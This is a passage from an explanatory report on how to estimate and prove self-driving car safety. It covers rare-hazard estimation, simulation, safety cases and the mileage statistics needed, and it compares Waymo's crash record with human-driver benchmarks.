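The two teams could tell their situations apart by checking whether any hazard had caused more than one incident. If each car has exactly ten incidents, the chance that all ten come from different hazards is 96 per cent for the first car and about 1 in 2,800 for the second. Good-Turing estimation is a general version of this idea, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies it to machine-learning systems. To estimate the rate of incidents from hazards that have not yet appeared, the developer counts the hazards that have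 appeared exactly once and divides that number by the miles driven. On average, the first team would count 9.9 of these hazards and the second 3.7. This gives average estimates of 0.99 and 0.37 incidents per million miles, which match the true rates.

To use this method, the developer has to keep the software unchanged during the test, or at least check each new incident against the old version, because fixing hazards promptly prevents repeat incidents. It also has to decide when two incidents count as the same hazard, which is hard because "construction zone" could be one hazard or hundreds. *Dash2Sim* (2026) lists things a zone may contain, including cones, arrow boards, lane closures that contradict the map and workers directing traffic by hand. For this calculation, a hazard should mean whatever a single fix removes. By that definition, Waymo's construction zones were more than one hazard,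 since its cars kept entering closed lanes after the company had recalled the software and returned to the freeways.

### What real roads are like

Hazards have a heavy tail when very rare ones together make up much of the total. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is true of self-driving cars. Liu and Feng wrote in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) that they knew of no definition or analysis of the problem, and later work mostly assumes an answer. *Dash2Sim* states that driving situations are heavy-tailed, while *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* calls them "potentially" heavy-tailed. Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on a 2018 slide. His more recent essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* says that engineers expect a heavy tail.

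There is better evidence that difficult situations are rare. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a dataset from Waymo, reports that an automatic search for rare and challenging situations selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent of the driving searched. After people reviewed the results and removed the ordinary scenes, 0.03 per cent of the driving remained. These figures don't show how many kinds of difficult situation there were.

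*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that extreme behaviour by human and automated drivers is more common than a bell curve would predict. A power law fitted the data closely, with an average R² of about 0.97. It describes how far drivers depart from normal behaviour, which is useful for simulating traffic, but a developer needs to know how many different hazards its own car has.

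The public record also doesn't show whether incidents come from a few common hazards or many rare ones. School buses, floods and construction zones keep coming up, but the most common hazards would show up first even if there were thousands of rare ones too. Real roads probably have both. Suppose that a car faces both the ten more common hazards and the thousand rare ones, and so starts with two incidents per million miles. Fixing the hazards found in the first 50 million test miles would cut the rate by about half, but fixing those found in the next 50 million would cut it by only 6 per cent. A developer that extrapolated from its early progress would greatly overestimate how much further testing would help.

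Koopman called this a ceiling. In the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warns that a developer who drives, waits for failures and fixes them might never reach acceptable safety, so the car also needs to detect when it meets something unexpected. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that companies have in effect conceded the point by relying on remote assistants. This works only if the car asks for help when it needs to, and if the assistant understands the scene, has the time and means to act, and is rarely wrong. Koopman considers getting the car to ask when it should a huge technical challenge. A developer can test whether its cars ask for help in situations it knows about, but testing for situations it doesn't know about is as hard as before.

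### What simulation adds

In simulation, a developer can stage dangerous encounters without endangering anyone, and far more often than they happen on real roads. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator whose traffic imitates recorded driving, except that road users sometimes do something dangerous. Each dangerous act has a trigger and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a much slower car may run into the back of it. The simulator makes such acts more common where they matter, then corrects for this when it calculates the crash rate. In principle, if it makes a pedestrian 1,000 times as likely to cross against a red light, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The group claims that this makes the estimate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

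Sun and colleagues tested Autoware Universe, a freely available driving program, in about 6,000 runs that took 936 hours. It crashed about once every 240 miles, while they put the average human driver at about one crash every 540,000 miles. In a separate demonstration, a car cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a complete stop, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. A developer who tested cut-ins and slow starts separately could easily have missed this crash.

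The crash rate leaves out every crash that would come from failing to detect something, because the group gave Autoware's planner perfect information about the surrounding traffic and the signals. It also depends on how realistic the other simulated drivers are. If the driver behind reacts more slowly than real drivers do, the simulator will produce too many rear-end collisions. Validating the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates would require the same software's crash rate on real roads. A comparison with human drivers cannot validate it, although Sun and colleagues say that the results do. More generally, Op den Camp and de Gelder argue that simulated results count as evidence only if the developer has validated the underlying models of sensors, vehicles and people.

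Koopman's 2018 objection to simulation was that it "only tests things you have thought of". TeraSim partly overcomes this limitation, since nobody had to script the sequence of a cut-in followed by a rear-end collision. It can combine familiar elements in new ways, and Koopman himself points out that many surprises are such combinations. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian leaning on a fixed pole, in which case the car should stop and then go, or a road worker holding the pole, in which case the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A simulator that includes both people can test both cases, but it can't reveal that a car drives into deep water unless it also includes deep water.

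A set of simulated tests also becomes less informative with repeated use, a problem Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call the pesticide paradox. A developer who fixes bugs until the car passes has shown only that the car lacks the bugs those tests can find. Keeping some tests away from the engineers who tune the software would help.

Supervised driving on public roads can reveal situations that nobody simulated, but it exposes the public to unfinished software. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a test programme therefore needs a safety case of its own. They add that supervisors find it harder to keep the car safe as the software improves. One likely reason is that people watch less closely when failures are rare.

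Developers can learn more from each mile by studying near misses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses fitting a curve to measurements such as the closest distance to each pedestrian, then using the curve's tail to estimate how often the distance would be zero. This is reasonable for errors that vary by degree, such as braking slightly late. It would work less well when the car never detects a pedestrian, because increasingly close passes may not precede such a failure.

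### A small safety case

Before release, the developer has to turn these results into an argument that the car is safe enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such arguments for a British defence laboratory, start from claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. A claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to check directly, so the developer divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one.

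Here is a small example for the taxi and the parked cars, using the braking figures from the Santa Monica discussion.

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On dry streets in daylight, the taxi stops for any child who steps out from behind a parked vehicle at least 3 metres ahead | The three sub-claims together |
| Sub-claim 1 | It passes parked vehicles at no more than 10 mph | Speed logs from supervised drives |
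| Sub-claim 2 | It detects the child and starts to brake within 0.3 seconds | Track tests with child-sized dummies |
| Sub-claim 3 | It brakes at 7 metres per second squared | Brake tests on dry asphalt |
| Assumptions | The dummies look like real children to the sensors, and the brakes stay in the condition in which engineers tested them | Inspections and measurements in service |

The stopping-distance formula supports the claim. At 10 mph the taxi travels 1.3 metres during the delay and 1.4 metres while braking, so it stops within 2.7 metres, short of a child 3 metres away. The claim doesn't cover children who appear closer than that. A full safety case would need another branch to argue that such encounters are rare enough and the impacts slow enough.

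If all the dummies wore grey, the tests could miss a problem with other colours. Koopman writes that his team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones. If the taxi's network takes one second to recognise a child in a yellow raincoat, the taxi travels 4.5 metres before it starts to brake, so it would hit a child 3 metres ahead at its full speed of 10 mph.

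Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish an undercutting defeater, which gives a reason to doubt a claim, from a rebutting one, which gives a reason to believe the opposite. The grey dummies undercut sub-claim 2, because the tests no longer show much about children in raincoats. A track test in which the taxi took a second to react would rebut it. The developer could then retrain the network, test it with dummies in many colours or make the taxi pass parked cars more slowly. It would then have to revise the case to match.

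A developer making a complete case also has to claim that it has found the hazards that matter. The earlier calculation implies that ten incidents in 10 million test miles, all with different causes, would be strong evidence against that claim, even if the developer had fixed all ten.

### What companies publish, and who sets the standard

UL 4600 requires a safety case built from claims and gives criteria for judging whether the case is acceptable. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that it does not prescribe how to construct the argument. That leaves room for different designs but makes two companies' cases hard to compare. Koopman, who often urges companies to follow industry standards, stated in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that he is the primary author of UL 4600.

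Waymo's 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explains how the company organises its safety argument and checks its credibility, but it is not the safety case itself. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the upper levels of its argument as a diagram of claims. Loba and colleagues note that the diagram omits the evidence for these claims because it is meant for communication with outsiders. They also find that many companies' safety reports only imply a line of argument. An outsider can use Aurora's diagram to look for a missing branch, such as one on emergency crews, but would need the test results to check whether a claim is true.

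Even in a full safety case, the developer looks for evidence that it has met its own standard, and it has a strong motive to find some. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) lists avoiding liability among the reasons for having a coherent argument. It reports that many people in the car industry treat the argument as something to finish at the end. It also cites earlier work warning that developers who do this build the argument around whatever evidence they already have, a bias that has contributed to severe incidents in aviation and elsewhere.

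They propose developing the argument together with the car. A first version comes after the requirements, a second comes after the early design and testing, and a third must be complete before the car enters service. The claims then determine which tests the team runs. A team that wrote down "detects any child within 0.3 seconds" at the start would have a reason to ask whether the car detects children in raincoats before it ordered the test dummies.

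Starting the case early helps with the order of work, but the company still has an incentive to write an easy claim and can do so on the first day. It is better to have someone argue against the case. Bloomfield and colleagues list the author's personal bias among the possible sources of doubt and suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim. This is a good remedy if the people who write the counter-case have access to the data and lose nothing by succeeding, so an internal team whose bonus depends on the release date would be a poor choice.

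### When one network does the driving

Some developers now use end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to turn sensor readings into steering and braking without separate programs for detecting, predicting and planning. Nolte and colleagues would expect much of the difficulty of arguing for safety to stay the same with end-to-end learning, because they trace it mainly to the open world. Their analysis of the parked cars supports this, since engineers can identify the dangerous speed and the hidden pedestrian before choosing any software.

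Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, see new hazards in vision-language-action models, which take instructions in ordinary language as well as camera images. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. They extend hazard analysis to cover both the instructions a car should follow and those it should refuse. They then build a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator with a camera as its only sensor. They analyse nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones.

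This is a useful template, but it does not yet show that such a car is safe. The car is simulated, and Yu and colleagues leave for future work ambiguous and malicious instructions, conflicting perceptions and how to handle uncertainty. The case also supports Nolte and colleagues more than it contradicts them. An ordinary hazard analysis would find the danger of reversing on command if it counted passengers among the people who can influence the car. Because passengers can say anything, their speech adds to the open world that the car must handle.

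The software's design matters more when the developer has to gather evidence. In a car with separate programs, an engineer can check whether the object list included the child before the car braked. An end-to-end network may have no such list, and it might have slowed down because of the school building in the picture. *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) recommends building in points where engineers can observe what a learned system is doing and check that it passes tests for the right reason. Vision-language-action models can produce explanations in words, but these are weak evidence of what caused the driving. A 2026 dataset paper makes this point in its title, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*.

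Repairs are also harder to trust. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses and failed. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour hard to remove, though he acknowledges that nobody has established the cause. The rare-hazard calculation assumes that every fix works. If only half do, the 10 million test miles lower the second car's incident rate by about 32 per cent instead of 63 per cent. Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the fault, so the developer has to repeat the tests the car has already passed.

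## How much road driving can prove

Once a self-driving car is on the road, people can count its crashes and deaths instead of arguing about hazards. Deaths matter most, but they are rare even with human drivers. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving car therefore has to drive a very long way without a death before that record is strong evidence of safety.

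### Miles without a death

Suppose that a self-driving car causes deaths at a rate of p per mile, and that the risk is the same on every mile. The chance of no death in n miles is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To rule out a rate of p or worse, the developer has to drive so far that a car this dangerous would almost certainly have killed someone. For a confidence of c, the chance that such a car has a clean record must be no more than 1 − c. This gives

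n = −ln(1 − c)/p

For 95 per cent confidence, the distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the rate. For the 2013 human rate, this comes to 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California fleet would need about two years.

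The 95 per cent means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering the distance without a death. It is not the probability that the car is safer than human drivers. The test also fails many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car with half the human death rate would fail 78 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would fail about a quarter of the time. After one death, the developer needs 435 million miles in total to reach the same confidence.

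The death rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock thought that better vehicle design might lower it further. Instead, it was about 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). With that higher rate as the benchmark, 224 million miles without a death would be enough to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers, even if the self-driving cars themselves had not become any safer.

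### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

A car that is only somewhat safer than human drivers will kill people, so the developer has to compare two death rates. Kalra and Paddock consider a car with a death rate 20 per cent below the human one. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause three deaths on average and this car 2.4, and nobody could tell the difference from a count. Over 5 billion miles, the averages are 54 and 43. A count that averages 43 typically varies by about 6.6, the square root of 43, so the gap of 11 is just large enough for 95 per cent confidence. In general, the distance is

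n = (1 − A)·z²/(A²·H)

where H is the human death rate, A is the fraction by which the car improves on it, and z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. Because A is squared, a car with half the improvement needs more than four times the miles.

After 5 billion miles, the developer still has only a 50 per cent chance of success, because the car will have more deaths than its average about half the time. Raising the chance to 80 per cent increases z to 2.487 and the distance to 11 billion miles. For a car that is 5 per cent better than human drivers, the same chance requires 215 billion miles. These figures also treat human drivers' death rate as exactly known, which it isn't.

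A lower standard would require fewer miles of driving, but somebody would have to justify it to the people on the road. Kalra and Paddock mention testing whether the car is no more than slightly worse than human drivers. If the public would accept a death rate up to 20 per cent above the human one, and the car's true rate was 20 per cent below it, the formula gives about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

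Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". Their conclusion still holds for proving a modest improvement before release. It applies less strongly to a car that is many times safer than human drivers and already has thousands in service, because fleets now cover in months the distance their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would cover in years.

### Adding what the developer already knows

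The classical calculation treats a car straight from the factory the same as one that has passed years of analysis and simulation. Bayesian statistics can take that earlier evidence into account. The assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible death rates, called the prior, and updates it with the road record. When there are few deaths or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify that shape in detail.

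*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) offers a way round this called Conservative Bayesian Inference. Before testing, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car meets its engineering target. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car once the test results are included.

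Call the target death rate ε and the prior confidence in it θ. If there have been no deaths, the least favourable prior has two parts:

- With probability θ, the car's death rate is exactly ε. A better car would be more likely to have a clean record, so the record would count for more.
- With probability 1 − θ, the rate is just above p, the rate that the developer wants to rule out. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose.

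A clean record over n miles has probability e^(−εn) in the first case and e^(−pn) in the second. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that the car is safe enough is then

c = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

and solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

With a target a hundred times better than the 2013 human rate, a developer that wants to be 95 per cent confident of at least matching human drivers needs these distances:

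| Prior confidence that the car meets its target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

If the developer starts out 90 per cent confident that the car is good, the odds are 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. A clean record over 69 million miles is just enough, because it is about 2.1 times as likely from a good car as from a bad one. With 50 per cent prior confidence, the required mileage is almost the same as in the classical calculation. With 95 per cent, the developer needs no driving at all, because it has already assumed what it set out to prove.

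### Where the prior confidence comes from

Prior evidence can therefore replace about 200 million miles of driving, but only if it is sound. If developers who claim 90 per cent confidence are right only half the time, the same calculation supports 68 per cent confidence in the car after 69 million clean miles, rather than 95 per cent.

The example also sets an extraordinary target of one death in 9 billion miles, and the developer has to be 90 per cent sure of meeting it before any road testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the work, suggests where such confidence might come from. If the car has a separate, fairly simple safety system, such as one that brings it to a stop, engineers can verify that system by conventional methods. Simulation without failures would add to the confidence. The starting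 value would be the share of similar past systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults over long service.

Driverless cars have little history of this kind, since few designs have been in use for long. A simple stopping system also helps only if something triggers it, and the car that drove into the San Antonio flood had slowed but not stopped. A developer might more believably claim 90 per cent confidence that its car has half the human death rate. It would then need to drive 137 million miles, which is still only half the distance the classical method requires.

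Under this method, if the assessor's only prior belief is that the car meets its target death rate, no amount of clean driving can justify confidence in a lower rate.

The method also requires far more driving after a death. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that blames its first death on bad luck and asks to continue testing. With 90 per cent prior confidence, the company would then need about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million to show that the car at least matches human drivers. The requirement rises because the least favourable prior changes after a death. The good car in that prior now has a nearly perfect death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not the good one. If the assessor ruled out anything better than one death per trillion miles, the requirement would fall to about 920 million miles. Before the death,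 this assumption about how safe a car could possibly be made almost no difference.

### Which miles count

All these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial with the same risk. Zhao and colleagues defend this as a first approximation, but cars in one city have the same weather, and one fault may affect every car in a fleet.

Suppose that a fleet drives 275 million miles every two years and is perfectly safe except in a kind of storm that comes once in four years on average. Each storm kills 12 people in the fleet's cars, which makes the fleet's average death rate twice that of human drivers. If the deaths were independent, the chance of two years without a death would be about 1 in 400, but because they happen 12 at a time, it is 61 per cent. Doubling the fleet would double the miles but leave this chance unchanged, because the cars would still go through the same weather. Observing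 the fleet for more years would raise the chance of seeing a storm.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests whose outcomes may be linked. The assessor adds a belief about whether failures tend to cluster, then counts both the total failures and those that immediately followed another failure. This is better than ignoring possible links, but a record with no deaths gives very little evidence about whether deaths would cluster.

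Risk also varies from place to place. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) found 3.5 times as many reported Waymo crashes per mile in Austin as in Phoenix. Some of this gap may come from the way Jang estimated each city's recent miles, using its share of Waymo's cumulative total, which would understate the miles in a newer market. Still, a model with one crash rate for all four cities in the study predicted each city badly from the other three, so an average across cities may be wrong for all of them.

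The human benchmark also depends on which miles are counted. The figure of 1.09 includes motorcycles, which have a death rate about 20 times the average. Without them the human rate is lower, so a self-driving car needs more miles to show that its own rate is as low.

The assumption that the software doesn't change is the hardest to defend. Jang's eleven months of data include three versions of Waymo's system, and the company has also changed its software through recalls. A developer that restarted its count with every version would never complete 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall risk might stay roughly constant if a separate safety system catches most failures of the learned software, but they concede that changing the learned software also changes which failures the safety system has to catch.

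### A new version or a new city

Throwing away all the old miles after every change would be wasteful, and keeping them all would be reckless. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues deals with both new cities and new software by asking how confident the assessor is that the risk is no worse than before. Suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough for 95 per cent confidence that it at least matches human drivers there. To reach the same confidence in a second city, it needs these additional miles without a death:

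| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Additional miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1 per cent requires 19 million miles because the method is based on the worst case, in which the car is almost perfect in the first city and slightly more dangerous than human drivers in the second. A clean record in the first city is what we would expect in this case, so only driving in the second can rule it out. By the same formula, a developer with 80 per cent confidence always needs at least about 160 million new miles, however many clean miles it already has.

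The car needs more miles in the second city (170 million) than it did in the first, even though it had no driving record when it started in the first. This is because the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence in the engineering target for the first city, but has only an indirect comparison for the second. If the simulations and the checks on the safety system apply equally well to both cities, the assessor should include that evidence directly when assessing the second.

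*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies evidence from winter driving to summer driving in the same city, with the car's software unchanged. It counts short driving scenarios instead of miles. In its example, the assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the car meets its target in each season and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit of winter evidence levels off. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor is 84 per cent confident that the failure rate is low enough, and adding 1,000 winter ones raises this to 90 per cent.

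The exchange rate depends on the 90 per cent, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support by supposing that 14 per cent of winter scenarios are difficult and 9 per cent of summer ones. This is a reason to expect summer to be easier, but the 90 per cent does not follow from it. Summer may also have fewer difficult scenarios overall but more of a particular kind that the car handles badly, such as children playing in the street. The argument applies only from winter to summer, so a clean summer would not show that the car is ready for winter.

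Jang takes the position of an insurer who must price a new service before it has any record. The method blends a city's own crash rate with the average of all the cities, and gives the city's own rate more weight as its record grows. In the simplest version, Phoenix's rate gets a weight of 46 per cent after an estimated 47 million miles, and Austin's gets 12 per cent after 7 million. A fuller version also accounts for the possibility that risk changes suddenly with each software release, and gives more weight to data from cities with similar streets.

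For Miami, which resembles San Francisco in the model, the fuller version predicts between 0.05 and 11 crashes per million miles. An insurer could set premiums to cover that much uncertainty, but a regulator could hardly claim to know the crash rate from such a wide range. The middle estimate of 0.68 is less than a quarter of the lowest rate in the four existing cities, which is another reason to distrust the forecast. Jang found no clear benefit from measuring similarity between cities, and calculates that detecting one reliably would take about twelve cities.

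The same reasoning applies to software. The safety-case templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include a separate argument about change, in which the developer must show that each change is adequate and was correctly implemented and deployed. If this argument raises confidence from 80 to 99 per cent that a new version is no worse than the old one, it saves about 150 million miles in the example above. The argument is easier to make for a small map correction than for a retrained network, in which any behaviour might have changed.

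### Counting injuries instead

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. In 2013 human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 71 for every death. By Kalra and Paddock's formulas, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car matches this rate. To show a 20 per cent improvement, again with an 80 per cent chance of success, a developer would need 161 million miles for injuries, compared with 11 billion for deaths. Waymo's cars cover the shorter distance in California in a little over a year.

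The comparison is fair only if people report injuries as consistently for self-driving cars as for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that human drivers cause about 103 injuries per 100 million miles, including those that go unreported. If a self-driving fleet caused 90 over the same distance and reported them all, it would appear worse than human drivers, whose reported rate is lower, even though it was better.

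A lower injury rate also doesn't guarantee a lower death rate. Self-driving cars may prevent many low-speed collisions, which injure people but rarely kill them, but still sometimes fail to detect a pedestrian at 40 mph. Suppose self-driving cars cause 31 injuries per 100 million miles, 60 per cent fewer than human drivers, but one death for every 25 injuries. Their death rate is 1.2 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate.

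A developer could try to justify using injuries as a proxy for deaths by showing that its injury crashes are no more likely to kill than human drivers' are. At 95 per cent confidence, this would take about 212 injuries without a death. At 31 injuries per 100 million miles, the car would have to drive nearly 690 million miles to accumulate them. Showing directly that its death rate was no higher than the human one would take only 275 million miles.

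Details of each crash would help more than the total number of crashes. A developer that knows the speed of impact and who was hit can use existing crash research to estimate how likely each crash was to kill someone. But these estimates cover only the kinds of crash that have already happened, and a rare failure at high speed may not be among them.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that counts mixing different kinds of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. They study a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one of their illustrations, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two in each way. If the log recorded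 only the total number of failures, the assessor would not know how many were missed dangers.

Disengagements, in which a human supervisor takes over from the software during testing, are even more frequent. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast them, and consider the forecasts useful for planning tests. They warn against using the disengagement rate to measure safety, because a company could lower the rate without making the car safer, for example by telling supervisors to take over less often.

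## What the crash record shows so far

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough driverless mileage for outsiders to calculate its crash rate. Studies by Waymo and others have consistently found fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, and far fewer injuries. The size of the difference depends partly on how the analyst estimates the human rate. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether their death rate is also lower.

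### The main comparisons

A team at Waymo released the first large study in December 2023, after 7.1 million driverless miles in three cities. Techyes (2023) reported that the cars had three crashes with injuries, all minor, or 0.41 per million miles, against 2.78 for human drivers. The journal version put the reduction in injury crashes at 80 per cent and the reduction in all police-recorded crashes at 55 per cent, according to Jang. A second Waymo study, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

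Insurance claims are a useful second measure because they depend on who was responsible. A liability claim is a demand that the company pay for harm to someone else, so there will rarely be one when a speeding driver hits a Waymo from behind. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with all human-driven cars in the same areas, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the gap.

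The most important outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It examined the federal crash reports for Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, and found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Human drivers in the same four metropolitan areas would have had about 203 over the same distance.

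Waymo's safety page has the newest figures, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in those four areas and Atlanta. The cars had about 183 crashes in which anyone was hurt, compared with 1,024 expected from the human benchmark, and three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected.

| Miles | Study by | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
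|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Waymo | Injury crashes | 0.41 | 2.78 | 85% (56 to 97) |
| 25.3 million | Swiss Re and Waymo | Property-damage claims | 0.36 | about 3 | 88% (77 to 95) |
| 25.3 million | Swiss Re and Waymo | Injury claims | 0.08 | about 1 | 92% (71 to 99) |
| 50 million | IIHS | Police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60 to 75) |
| 50 million | IIHS | Injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68 to 89) |
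| 271.3 million | Waymo | Injury crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| 271.3 million | Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |

IIHS calculated its own intervals. The others are calculated from Waymo's counts using the Poisson distribution, treating the human rate as exactly known. All of the intervals account only for chance. If the benchmark is wrong, more miles will narrow the interval but won't correct the error.

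The results have held steady as the fleet has grown. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes at 170.7 million miles in December 2025, and the same figure at 220 million miles in March (Waymo, 2026). A running total can hide a small recent decline, but for this one to stay at 82 per cent, the reduction from April to June alone must have been roughly 80 to 85 per cent.

### How to build a human benchmark

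Police records and official traffic estimates give a raw crash rate for human drivers. Before comparing it with a driverless fleet's rate, analysts have to make sure both rates cover similar roads, account for unreported crashes, and decide which crashes to count.

Both Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove few miles or none. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. They average three crashes per million miles overall. The fair benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown is five.

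Unreported crashes are harder to deal with. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them, counting every 100 recorded crashes as 147. Without this correction, its 82 per cent reduction would be 74 per cent. Teoh and colleagues instead removed trivial crashes from the driverless side. For each report, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They judged that the answer was no for 78 per cent of 736 reports from all operators. These judgements are subjective, but police had some involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes they considered reportable and only 16 per cent of the others.

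Crash rates also depend on whether analysts count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has the same record as either driver. Comparing its rate with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as the human drivers. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for its own cars and for human drivers.

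These choices can make a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's injury-crash rate there is 0.67 per million miles, 90 per cent below its human benchmark of 6.71. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27, which makes Waymo's rate only 47 per cent lower. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for less than a third of the difference between the two benchmarks in ratio terms. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's benchmark is matched to where its cars drive, including the densest streets.

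Waymo's weighting is better in principle, since a taxi fleet does not drive like the average resident of the region. But its benchmark is five times as high as another one for the same city, which calls for some caution. When Teoh and colleagues applied their own rules to both Waymo and human drivers in San Francisco, they found that Waymo had 76 per cent fewer injury crashes and 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. Their human crash rate is also uncertain, because the official estimate of human driving there jumped by 29 per cent in 2024, possibly due to a data error.

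### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

The benchmark matters most for crashes with people outside cars, because there are few to count. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's study found 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with both cyclists and motorcyclists. Over 271.3 million miles, its safety page reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 82 per cent fewer that injured motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues had only five such crashes. They estimated 76 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, but the interval ran from 97 per cent fewer to 69 per cent more. They also found 19 per cent more crashes with cyclists than for human drivers, based on three crashes.

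One way to test Waymo's newer results is to set its crash counts against the human rates from the IIHS study:

| Person hit | Waymo injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) | Expected, IIHS rates | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84 to 97) | 23 | 69% (37 to 88) |
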